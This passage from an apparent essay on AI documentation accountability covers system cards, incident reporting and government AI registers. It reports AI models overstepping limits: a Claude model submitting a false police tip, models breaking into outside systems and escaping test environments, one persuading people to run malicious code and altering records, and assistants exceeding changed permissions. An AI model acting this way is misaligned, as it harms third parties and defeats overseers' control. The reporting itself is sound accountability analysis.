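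A stranger can thus question a hobbyist's card more easily than a company's, though the hobbyist may never reply.

Deciding who should write a model's card gets harder once other people start changing the model. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to give it a specialty or a different manner. Tang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, in which some original models had tens of thousands of descendants. These descendants often have less documentation than the original and can behave very differently. Tang and colleagues also cite an industry study in which some fine-tuned models were 21 times as likely to produce toxic text as the models they were based on.

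Suppose a company releases a model with a card that reports a low score for toxic text. A hobbyist fine-tunes the model on insults from an internet forum, then uploads the result with the same card. The card still describes the company's model accurately, but its toxicity score is badly wrong for the hobbyist's version. The company can't reasonably be expected to test thousands of strangers' versions. The hobbyist may lack the computing power or skill to rerun the tests, but he should at least say that the scores are for the original model.

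Earlier studies of documentation date from when a single organization usually built and described a model. They mostly found that people knew what to write but lacked the time, the incentive or their managers' support. The developers Tang and colleagues interviewed had a more basic problem, because they were unsure what they could measure about a model that people use for almost anything. They were also unsure whose job it was to document bias, the risks of a particular use, or the intended uses themselves. Someone who fine-tunes a model can assume that its original developer has covered bias, while that developer assumes that bias depends on what people do with the model later. Tang and colleagues recommend that the parties agree on who documents what. That could work for a few companies with contracts between them, but I would not expect strangers who share models for fun to reach such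 an agreement.

### The provider's tests and the customer's product

Customers who use the model unmodified face a similar problem, because a system card describes how the model did in the provider's tests. OpenAI ran many of the safety tests in the GPT-6 Astra card without the filters and monitors used in deployment. It also chose difficult conversations that earlier models had handled poorly, and it warns that the error rates are not typical of ordinary use. Such tests are a sensible way to compare one model with the next, but they are less help to a council that wants to know how often its chatbot will mislead a tenant.

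In late September, OpenAI added an appendix to GPT-6 Astra's card to cover dots, its set of assistants that run on the model and work continuously across a person's email, messages and calendar. Although the model and the company were the same, OpenAI wrote new rules for when the assistants must ask permission and ran new tests. In one test, it sent dots 50,000 simulated emails, of which 16,600 were attacks, and recorded no successful attack. On several other tests, the results were close to those for the model in OpenAI's coding tool.

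In one of the new tests, OpenAI found a weakness that matters mainly in long-running work. It gave dots a first task, then a series of related tasks, then a last one, and changed what the assistant was allowed to do along the way, often without telling it. Reviewers flagged 8.6% of runs for moderately overstepping the limits when there were five tasks in between, and 19.7% when there were ten. In some of these runs, for instance, the assistant carried information from one job into an unrelated one. OpenAI found no severe breaches, and it notes that the same thing can happen in its coding tool. A customer would struggle to predict the increase from tests of single tasks.

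A company that builds its own assistant on GPT-6 Astra gets the system card but no appendix about its product, so it has to run its own tests of the product. It may have far fewer testers than OpenAI. It may also have little power to bargain for more information because, as Tang and colleagues note, companies that build on these models depend on a handful of suppliers.

IBM has proposed a suitable format for describing the whole product, the fact sheet, which covers the system around a model as well as the model. Of the three documentation formats that Puhlfürß and colleagues compared, it was the only one that mentioned how an organization keeps a system accurate over time. But having a format does not determine who fills it in. If a supplier builds a grant chatbot on another company's model and sells it to a government department, the department's register entry may be the only public description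 of the finished product, and some of the supplier's facts in it will come from the model company's system card. If the model company then corrects a score, as OpenAI did with HealthBench, it records the change in its own log, and someone at the supplier has to notice the correction before the department can hear about it.

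## Who reports incidents, and do the reports correct the standing records?

An incident gives an organization another chance to discover that a record is wrong. But nobody was required to reread the register entry after the council's chatbot misled a tenant in May. Central departments must update an entry after a "substantive change", but a tool can give a harmful answer without changing.

An incident leads to a better record only if several people act in turn. Someone has to notice what happened, someone has to find out why, someone with enough authority has to agree to disclose it, and someone has to update the card or the entry. By that last step, the investigators have finished, and the people who wrote the card may be busy with the next model.

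### A false tip in Philadelphia

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It made up a tip, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene. According to *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), an ABC News story on the website of the radio station 102.5 The Bone, Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model's instructions prohibited several kinds of action but not submitting forms.

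The police could not have reported the incident, even though they had the tip in their files, because it had gone to spam and never reached a detective. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that officers found it only after Anthropic told them about it. Even a detective who read it would have had little reason to suspect that an AI model wrote it.

The dates below come from the police, Anthropic's posts, and a letter to the company from members of Congress, which the Office of Rep. Casar published.

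| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the false tip |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing transcripts of its own tests |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports three cases in which Claude broke into outside systems |
| 9 September | Anthropic adds a fourth case and withdraws part of its first explanation |
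| 28 September | Anthropic finds the false tip |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report on the tip and similar cases |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was in fact 81 days, because Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police. It may have spent some of those nine days working out what had happened, though a phone call would have let the police check at once whether a detective was following a false lead. But most of the delay came from Anthropic not knowing about the tip, so a legal deadline for reporting AI incidents that runs from the day of discovery would have covered only the nine days.

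Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, explains that the company knew so little because its monitoring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward. It also said that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted its July investigation. *Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI Agents* (Syzov, 2026), an article in Ukrainian, reports that the October cases came from the review that began in July. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have found the tip much later or not at all.

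Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. It then discovered that it had overlooked a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. In its assessment of 9 September, Anthropic describes a second search of about 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of which it passed to Claude for closer review. That search found no other case as severe as the four break-ins. A false tip is less severe than a break-in, so one could still have been undiscovered in the logs, though a reader could easily have taken the statement for an all-clear.

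It is unclear which team found the tip or who decided to disclose it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) appeared under the company's name, like its system cards. The police still met Anthropic representatives after learning of the tip, as Rosenberg (2026) reports in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*. In Bovens's terms, the police acted as a fairly effective forum, since they questioned the company and then criticized it in public, but they could do so only because the company had told them about the tip.

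### What the company decides to leave out

Anthropic did not name the organizations whose websites Claude had misused and limited the detail it gave about each case, partly because the organizations asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies, as The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026) notes. Anthropic says it notified every agency involved and briefed the White House.

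These are good reasons, but they leave Anthropic's report as the only public account of what happened at the unnamed sites, so outsiders can't check the company's judgment that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The Philadelphia case is an exception because the police spoke to the press themselves, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) carried their account on the day Anthropic's report came out.

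In their letter, members of Congress called Anthropic's unwillingness to give them the information they had requested "deeply concerning". They asked it to commit to publishing a full timeline and the complete findings of METR, a nonprofit evaluator of AI models that Anthropic had engaged to investigate the break-ins. They also complained that the earliest break-in, which they dated to April, had gone undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic took even longer, about seven months, to find the fourth case. It found that case in August while gathering transcripts for METR, so preparing for the outside review helped uncover it.

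A company can also hide an incident by redacting part of a longer report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic redacted one incident from a risk report even though Claude, which had read the passage, judged it important and said the company could publish it in some form. The article also reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in how the company is run, can demand an outside audit of these reports but had not done so.

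### When the incident report is itself wrong

Anthropic published its July report on the break-ins quickly, but part of it did not hold up. The company had written that the incidents were closer to operational failures. A testing partner had mistakenly left internet access on, and Claude seemed to attack real companies because it believed they were part of a simulation. The main evidence for this belief was that Claude repeatedly wrote this in its reasoning.

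In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation. Its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts with different evidence. Stronger evidence that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully change Claude Mythos 5's behavior until that evidence became unambiguous. The company now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the faulty setup, and said it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude said it believed. It said it made this mistake because it wanted to disclose quickly.

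An organization can therefore be too late in telling the people it affected about an incident, yet still explain the cause before its investigators understand it. It is easier to be both prompt and accurate if the organization reports the event first and leaves the cause open. The Philadelphia police could have used the date and text of the tip long before anyone understood why Claude sent it. Anthropic deserves credit for openly correcting its explanation, but people who read only the July report will still have the wrong one.

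### Did anyone amend the system cards?

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 dates from October 2025, nine months before the tip, and covers the model's safety when it works autonomously, among other subjects. It is unclear whether Anthropic has amended the card since.

The logged changes to two other cards from the same months suggest that Anthropic uses its change logs to correct or clarify what it published at release, as it did with the April and June corrections to later cards. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) fixed typos and a caption in the card for Claude Opus 4.5, moved some details, and added a link and a paragraph clarifying how it trains the model. The change log in the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 records one correction, to an author's name in a footnote. None of these changes added behavior that the company discovered later.

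Anthropic puts such discoveries in separate reports. It said in September that it was setting up a regular process for this, with clear criteria for what it reports and when, and the October report was part of that effort. One reason to keep these reports separate is that a system card is a dated account of what the company knew at release, and constant rewriting would obscure that. But someone who opens the Haiku 4.5 card to see whether the model is safe for filling in web forms has no reason to search for a blog post from a year later. Anthropic could solve this in a few minutes by adding a dated line to the change log with a link to the October report.

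The case for an amendment is stronger for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said that the break-ins were more serious than the behavior described in its earlier cards, and that its pre-release testing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It then built a simulated version of the exercise that could not be solved within the permitted limits. In that simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how far simulated results apply to the real world, but anyone choosing among these models would want those figures next to the original test results.

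### Cruise and the October 2023 crash

Anthropic took months to learn what its model had done. Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, had the facts within hours and still filed a false report. Investigators documented the Cruise case unusually well, though it is no longer current because General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

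Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan to find out what its staff had told officials and the press. The lawyers interviewed 88 people and collected more than 200,000 documents for their *Report to the Boards of Directors* (2024). They found that more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, lawyers and communications staff, knew the car had dragged a pedestrian before Cruise met officials the next day. In several of those meetings, staff relied on a video of the whole crash, which they tried to play over a poor internet connection. Some officials probably could not see the dragging, and nobody from Cruise described it aloud. Communications staff had told journalists that the car braked hard after another driver's hit-and-run, and they did not correct that account once they knew more.

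Cruise also had to file a written report with the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). By the lawyers' account, a paralegal did much of the drafting. Both the report and the update Cruise filed about ten days later left out the dragging. This is an extreme case of the problem of many hands. More than 100 people could have corrected the text, and each could assume that somebody closer to the regulators had already done it. Cruise should have required one senior person who had watched the video to approve the report before it was filed.

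The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward government, and did not conclude that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. Their findings deserve some caution because Cruise was paying for the investigation. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under that agreement. It had already accepted penalties of $112,500 from California's utilities regulator in June and $1.5 million from NHTSA in September, bringing the total to about $2.1 million. The injured woman reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million in a separate settlement. Prosecutors charged the company but none of its employees, though the chief executive resigned in November 2023 and Cruise dismissed nine other leaders a month later. California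 suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars three weeks after the crash, which probably hurt the company more than any of the fines.

The incident eventually led to a public correction of the standing record. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and told NHTSA that after some collisions a car might pull over when it should stay where it was. A carmaker that recalls a product has to describe the defect to the regulator, but no comparable requirement forces an AI company to revise a system card.

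### What US crash reports must contain

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies that run automated vehicles to report crashes under a standing general order. At the time of the Cruise crash, a company had one day to first report a serious collision. The agency relaxed the order in June 2025, and that version gives a company five days to report a crash involving a driverless car if someone dies or goes to the hospital, if the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or if an airbag inflates. The company must report lesser crashes monthly if they cause more than $1,000 of damage.

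The longer deadline does little harm in cases like Cruise's, where staff knew the facts by the next morning and left them out. NHTSA publishes data from the reports, but a company can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the driving software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. A researcher would need all three to compare a crash with what the company had said about its cars.

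### Reports compiled by outsiders

The best-known outside collection is the AI Incident Database, which McGregor described in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021). Anyone can submit a news article or other public account of harm involving AI, which editors check and group with other accounts of the same event. The editors do not need permission from the company involved, so they can record harms it would rather not discuss. They can also record problems that users notice first, such as GPT-4o's flattery after OpenAI's April 2025 update.

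However, the editors depend on what has already become public. They could not have listed the false tip before October, because the only people who knew of it worked at Anthropic. In the first days after the Cruise crash, they would have relied on news stories based partly on Cruise's incomplete account. They also usually cannot see a system's logs, and often cannot tell which version of a model was running.

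An outside body that runs its own tests is much better placed to report incidents. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests. According to KRDO, the institute said the model had sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run malicious code, and had altered earlier records after its actions were challenged. Anthropic replied that the institute had tested the model under "deliberately permissive conditions", with its safeguards removed and no specific limits on how it could use the internet.

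Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of what it did in the four break-ins the company reported on. Anthropic said clearly that this assessment excluded the institute's case, but someone who read only the company's report would have come away with a milder picture of the model than someone who also read the institute's account.

### Has anyone checked incidents against the documentation?

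No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a set of incidents with what each system's own card or register entry said at the time. Such a study would show how often these records warn readers of what later goes wrong. It would be hard to do, because the researchers would need the version of the system involved, the text of the record on that date, and a sentence in that text specific enough for the incident to contradict.

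Anthropic's September assessment comes closest to correcting the standing records. The company compared the break-ins with its earlier system cards and found that it had already described biased reasoning and recklessness, but only in milder forms. For example, it had reported that Claude Fable 5 made excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business. By this account, the cards described the right kinds of fault but understated how serious they could become. However, Anthropic was assessing its own cards, and it based the assessment on four incidents that all happened in tests built by the same partner.

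## Do register entries stay accurate from year to year?

AI companies mostly don't revise a system card after its first weeks, but US federal agencies have to publish a new inventory of their AI systems every year. Anyone who keeps the old inventories can compare descriptions of the same system from different years. These comparisons reveal several kinds of error, some of which can't be detected from the latest inventory alone.

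### Four faults

The entry for the department's grant chatbot could go wrong in four ways.

| Fault | What the department did | What a reader finds | What would reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never listed | It never wrote an entry | Nothing | An internal list of tools |
| Listed late | It launched the chatbot in March and published the entry the next January | An accurate entry, from January on | The launch date, if the entry includes it |
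| Not updated | It kept the old entry after the supplier changed the model | A plausible entry that is now wrong | Trying the chatbot |
| Overwritten | It published a new entry that leaves out or changes what the old one contained | A tidy current entry | A saved copy of the old entry |

The council failed to update its housing entry after the supplier swapped the model. The two police forces made the same mistake when they put their domestic abuse tool on hold. Overwriting is harder to spot because the department did revise the entry, and the new version may contain no false sentences. If officials leave blank a field they filled in last year, the entry can still describe the system accurately but in less detail.

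### Matching entries across three years

To find overwritten answers, a researcher first has to know that two entries describe the same system. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, worked this out for the inventories of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which grew from 710 entries to 2,133 and then 3,611. (A palimpsest is a manuscript page that someone scraped clean and wrote over.)

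Permanent reference numbers would have made it easy to match entries across years, but the public file for 2024 had none. The numbers for 2023 and 2025 followed different formats, and 704 of the 2025 entries had no number. None of the matches relied on a number. Agencies do assign these numbers. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, forbids agencies to reuse a retired system's number but lets them delete the column of numbers from the version they publish.

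Das and colleagues had to rely mainly on titles. They first paired entries from the same agency that had identical titles, using the bureau name to separate duplicates, such as two Justice Department entries called "Thomson Reuters CLEAR". They also accepted pairs in which one long title began with the other. For the remaining entries, a program scored every possible pair for similarity, with the title counting for 72% of the score, the description for 20% and the bureau for 8%. It then chose the set of pairs with the highest total score, using each entry at most once.

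One of the researchers reviewed the more likely pairs by hand because the scores alone were not enough to decide close cases. For example, "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" scored 0.51 and were the same system, while "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" scored 0.48 and were different systems. Between 2024 and 2025, the reviewer accepted 170 of 186 such pairs, bringing the total to 1,332.

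More than a third of the 2024 entries, 801 in all, have no known counterpart in 2025. Das and colleagues rightly avoid calling these systems discontinued, since an agency may have renamed, merged or split them. OMB's rules require an agency to list a retired system once more, marked as retired, before dropping it, so retirement alone should not leave an entry without a counterpart. But an agency may also remove a system that no longer meets the criteria for inclusion, or report a common commercial product only in a separate list. Someone looking for one of the 801 would struggle to find out which of these had happened.

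Comparing the answers was also difficult because OMB kept changing the questions. The public file had 10 fields in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. For example, OMB asked in 2024 whether a system could act without direct human involvement, then dropped the question the next year. Some questions apply only to certain systems, such as those already in use. A missing answer may therefore mean only that the agency no longer had to give one.

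To avoid blaming agencies for changes in the rules, Das and colleagues compared answers about a system only when the agency had to answer the question in both years. They could not do this for 2023 because OMB's file for that year came without definitions of which answers were compulsory. The restriction makes the results fairer but shrinks the sample, especially for questions about safeguards. In both years, agencies had to state how they obtained the system for 548 of the 1,332 matched systems, but had to state whether anyone had assessed its impact for only 26. Nine of those 26 had an answer in the earlier year but not the later one, and none gained an answer. That is worrying, but 26 systems are too few to support a general conclusion.

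### One department's gains and another's losses

The main results concern four routine questions.

| Question | Systems compared | Answer appeared in 2025 | Answer vanished in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did the agency obtain the system? | 548 | 116 | 5 |
| What data did developers use to train or test it? | 548 | 140 | 46 |
| Does it involve information that identifies people? | 485 | 102 | 90 |
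| Does it have a security authorization? | 548 | 110 | 89 |

The Justice Department supplied 89% of the new answers, and the Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 84% of the lost ones. Outside Justice, only about 50 answers were new, while Veterans Affairs alone lost nearly 200. A count for the whole government would still show agencies becoming more open, because new answers outnumbered lost ones by about two to one.

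Justice and Veterans Affairs both abruptly changed how they handled the question about identifying information. In 2024 Justice left it blank for every system that required an answer, but in 2025 it left none blank. Veterans Affairs answered it for nearly all its systems in 2024 and left it blank for all 159 in 2025.

The Care Assessment Needs Score, which Veterans Affairs uses to identify high-risk patients, is one of the systems whose answers were missing a year later. In 2024 the department wrote that the data included patients' medical conditions, laboratory results, medications and social history. It listed race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status among the factors the model used. It also stated that the system involved no identifying information, which is surprising for a tool that draws on health records. In 2025 the department left all three questions blank.

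Nothing in the 2025 entry indicates that the system had changed. A patient who wonders whether race affects the score can find the answer in the 2024 file, if he knows the file exists. If he reads only the 2025 entry, he will not learn that the department ever answered the question, or whether it still stands by its surprising answer about identifying information.

Agencies also changed some of their answers. In 2024 the Interior Department reported a security authorization for about three quarters of its systems, and in 2025 it reported none for 88%. Among systems matched across the two years, 52 went from yes to no. Officials may have read the question differently the second time, since an authorization can cover a larger system that contains the AI. Interior probably did not revoke dozens of authorizations in a year.

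Homeland Security changed its register entry for the Hurricane Score between 2024 and 2025 without explaining why. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the department, used this tool to rate how likely a noncitizen was to abscond while a case was pending. In 2024 the department named two sources of error, false positives and bias, and reported a process for contesting the result. In 2025 it mentioned only false positives, no longer listed country of origin among the factors the model used, and said the law ruled out an appeal. The department may have changed the model, or its lawyers may have corrected an earlier mistake about appeals. A noncitizen preparing a case would want to know which explanation was right.

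### What the pattern suggests about agency routines

Someone probably changed how Veterans Affairs filled in or published the form. If staff reviewed each system separately, answers would appear and disappear unevenly across a department, and 159 teams are unlikely to have all forgotten in the same year whether their systems handled identifying information. A central office might have started or stopped completing one column for everybody. A spreadsheet export might have dropped some answers, or lawyers might have decided to withhold them.

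In any of these cases, the people who run a system could know the answer but have no control over whether the public sees it. Asking them to be more careful would then achieve nothing. The department would need someone to maintain the whole inventory, compare the new file with last year's before publication, and ask why a column has gone blank.

However, this explanation is an inference from the pattern. Das and colleagues studied published files and did not interview officials, so they cannot say why Justice began answering, why Veterans Affairs stopped, or whether the answers in either year were true. A field that Justice filled in for the first time counts as a gain even if the answer is wrong or repeats a stock sentence, as some of the department's other answers do. The study may also have missed systems that agencies renamed heavily, and those could have changed the most.

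The two departments' records on another task also suggest that the blanks do not measure general diligence. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place for their riskiest systems. FedScoop's *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* lists Veterans Affairs, which had left its blanks empty, among the agencies that met the requirements. Das and colleagues note, however, that it completed its answers after the deadline and moved some systems to categories that needed no safeguards. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that Justice, which had just filled in its blanks, was among the agencies that lagged behind.

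### Homeland Security's revision of July 2026

Between yearly inventories, OMB only encourages agencies to update their entries, but for the April deadline on "high-impact" systems, agencies had to revise their inventories as needed to show that they had complied. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency had to test such a system, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide a way to appeal, among other things, or stop using it.

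The Department of Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact systems, did not post its revised inventory until July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares it with the January version. The department had generally filled in the missing safeguard answers. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked what happened between April and July, when the public could not see whether those safeguards existed. The department may have had them in place and published late, or it may have kept using systems it should have stopped using.

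ICE has a tool that translates speech during immigration interviews. In January the department listed it as not yet deployed, but in July it listed the tool as deployed since June 2025. The January entry was therefore about seven months out of date when it appeared, and the public learned that the tool was in use only after a year, too late for the people interviewed during that time. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, criticized the delay but praised the new entry, in which the department named the supplier, the risks and the steps taken to reduce them.

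The department's other changes removed information. ICE had reported that a tool for capturing and analyzing license plates became operational in September 2025. In July it moved the tool back to the pilot stage without explanation and deleted every answer about safeguards. Those answers had all read "in-progress", so the deletion removed little detail, but it did remove the department's admission that the work was unfinished. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another part of the department, reclassified an identity-checking app for travelers as not high-impact. It gave no reason and erased the safeguard section it had filled in. Bowman said CBP had done the work and then deleted the evidence of it.

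OMB exempts small, short pilots from the minimum safeguards, and it does not hold systems below the high-impact level to the same standard. That can explain why the department no longer had to answer the questions, but not why anyone deleted existing answers. The department could have kept them and noted the date the requirement ended.

The Transportation Security Administration also deleted its entry for AskTSA, which sorted the public's questions and summarized complaints for human staff. The department had reported it as in use since December 2024. In the same revision, the department marked four other systems as retired, including the Hurricane Score, so officials knew how to record that a tool was no longer in use. Without a reason for the deletion, a reader cannot tell whether the agency stopped using AskTSA or decided the tool no longer needed an entry.

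Homeland Security deserves some credit for revising its inventory mid-year. The reporter could find these problems because the department had published two versions six months apart. If an agency publishes once a year and makes no revisions in between, its mistakes take longer to show up. Anex-Ries thought other agencies could learn from the attempt, since so much changes in a year.

### Tools that were missing from the list

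Das and colleagues could only study systems that agencies had listed. Finding unlisted systems requires a second source, such as the records on immigration enforcement that three advocacy groups obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, reports that ICE was using about 42 AI tools internally in May 2024, when the public inventory showed 23.

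On these figures, the public could see little more than half of the agency's tools. The gap of 19 tools does not prove that ICE broke the rules, because Mackler compares totals rather than individual tools, and the two lists may have grouped or defined AI tools differently. Some tools may also have been too new for the latest yearly inventory, or legally exempt from it. OMB's current guidance, for example, excludes national security systems and lets agencies withhold a system from the public if publishing it would conflict with the law, but not to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment. Homeland Security decides for itself which systems are too sensitive to list, so outsiders cannot check whether it follows that rule.

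The same records are more reassuring about CBP. They list about 75 AI systems, 62 of them active, and the agency's public page now lists roughly 60 active ones. There is no obvious shortfall, though the two lists could contain different tools despite their similar totals.

A whole agency can be missing from the register too. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that the Small Business Administration published its first public list of AI uses in March 2026, two months after the deadline for the 2025 inventory. Any tools the agency used in earlier years had no public entry at the time.

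### An earlier audit

Some of these problems have existed since the inventories began. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 15 of the 20 agency inventories from an early round, fiscal year 2022, were incomplete or inaccurate. Of 1,241 entries, 346 lacked the system's stage of development. Agencies had also included 277 research projects that they should have left out. Veterans Affairs gave one system's stage as "FDA approved", which was not one of the options, and its officials said that none of the options fitted.

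The five agencies with complete inventories had only 19 entries between them, including four from the Justice Department. By 2024 the department had at least 189 entries and was leaving whole columns blank, so its earlier inventory may have passed the audit more because it was short than because the department had a reliable procedure.

Agencies blamed the problems in their AI inventories on staff errors, different readings of the instructions and, in one case, the expectation that research projects would soon go into use. Clearer forms can fix many of these clerical problems. GAO mainly compared the inventories with OMB's instructions and looked for missing or duplicate data. It did not test the AI systems, so an agency could have passed with a complete but false description.

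After its audit, GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories. In March 2024, Homeland Security submitted its 2023 inventory as proof that it had done so, but GAO found that gaps remained.

### Who keeps the old versions?

In Germany, outsiders cannot even find out the rules for updating entries. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, audited the two main platforms that list AI systems. One covers public administration and had 115 active systems in May 2026. The other promotes AI research and innovation and listed 1,305 projects, many from outside government. Participation in both appears to be voluntary, and neither was set up mainly to inform the public.

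Peljto and colleagues turned a 2025 proposal for a national German register into a checklist for their audit. Under that proposal, which Lorenz wrote for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, organizations would get an automatic reminder every four months. They would update an entry after any substantial change, and again within four weeks of shutting the system down. Neither platform publishes a duty to update entries, and the auditors could not tell whether either platform has an internal one or keeps a history of changes. Das and colleagues cite the audit for the stronger claim that the platforms do not keep versions.

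Lorenz also wanted the national register to store both the date each fact became true and the date the register recorded it. For ICE's translation tool, those dates would be June 2025 and July 2026, so any reader could see the delay. Readers could also tell whether an entry was wrong from the start or went out of date later.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements* requires each Australian government agency to update its statement every year, after any significant change, and whenever something new materially affects the statement's accuracy. The Digital Transformation Agency maintains only a list of links to the statements and leaves their content to each agency, according to its *Australian Government AI transparency statements*.

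An outsider, Ben Swift of the Australian National University, therefore keeps the history with a program that checks every statement daily, saves a copy and notes what changed. By June 2026 it had recorded 436 changes to 112 statements, according to APS AI Tracker's *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*. Many of those changes are cosmetic, so the total overstates how active agencies were.

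APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner* records 12 versions of the statement from the regulator for privacy and freedom of information, but only one substantive change. The office had stated that it did not use AI for any of its functions. In October 2026 it replaced this with a list of uses, including corporate work, advice to the public and case management. The text had the placeholder "XXXXX" where the date of the last update should have been. The tracker also records a stated date of 22 October, perhaps from elsewhere on the page. The tracker's summary is AI-written, so the saved text is the safer guide.

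The placeholder is a small slip, though it suggests that nobody read the final page carefully. It matters more that readers can't tell when the old denial stopped being true. The office may have updated its statement the same week it began using AI, or staff may have already been using AI for months. Only the office's internal records could show which happened, because the saved copies show only when the statement changed.

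Australia's securities regulator handles this better. It keeps a dated table of changes in its statement. When it split the roles of accountable official and chief AI officer between two executives, it added a line dated 4 September 2026, and APS AI Tracker picked up the change the next day. Visitors can see on the page that the roles changed, so they don't have to search an outside archive. They still rely on the regulator to log every change that matters, but they can check the table against Swift's daily copies.

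## Why do model and system cards fall behind the models?

After an AI company stops correcting a system card, it goes on adjusting the product for months, often under the same name.

### What can change after the card comes out

The most basic change is to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A company can train a model further and release the new weights under the old name. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI counted five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

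Such an update can change behavior a great deal. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the old and new versions on conversations that earlier models had tended to handle badly. Where the user showed signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the share of answers within OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 93%. On a test of factual questions, the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI published these results 24 days after the update, and until then its published scores described a version that was no longer ChatGPT's default.

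OpenAI has since become quicker, at least for some updates. According to *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT's ordinary chats on 6 August and gave them their own card the same day. The July versions stayed in use in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, an assistant for longer tasks, so a subscriber could use two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI distinguished by month. In November, OpenAI's list of cards, *Deployment safety*, included separate documents for October updates to two GPT-6 models. When Anthropic updated Claude Opus 4, it avoided this confusion by giving the new version its own number, Claude Opus 4.1, as well as an addendum.

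A company can also change how a model behaves without changing its weights, by editing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message) or settings such as how long the model reasons. In the spring of 2026, users complained for six weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the decline to three changes to the product, none of them to the weights. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because the interface seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. A change to caching caused further trouble until 10 April. On 16 April, the company added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse, and removed the instruction four days later. Anthropic says that at first neither its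 staff's use of the tool nor its tests reproduced the problems.

Even if the system cards for those models were accurate throughout, a programmer would still have got worse code than the scores led her to expect. Anthropic explained the episode in an engineering post, but whether it also added a note to the cards is unclear. OpenAI handles such changes similarly. When it rewrote GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt in January 2026 to make the model more conversational, it described the change in a short entry in its *Model Release Notes*.

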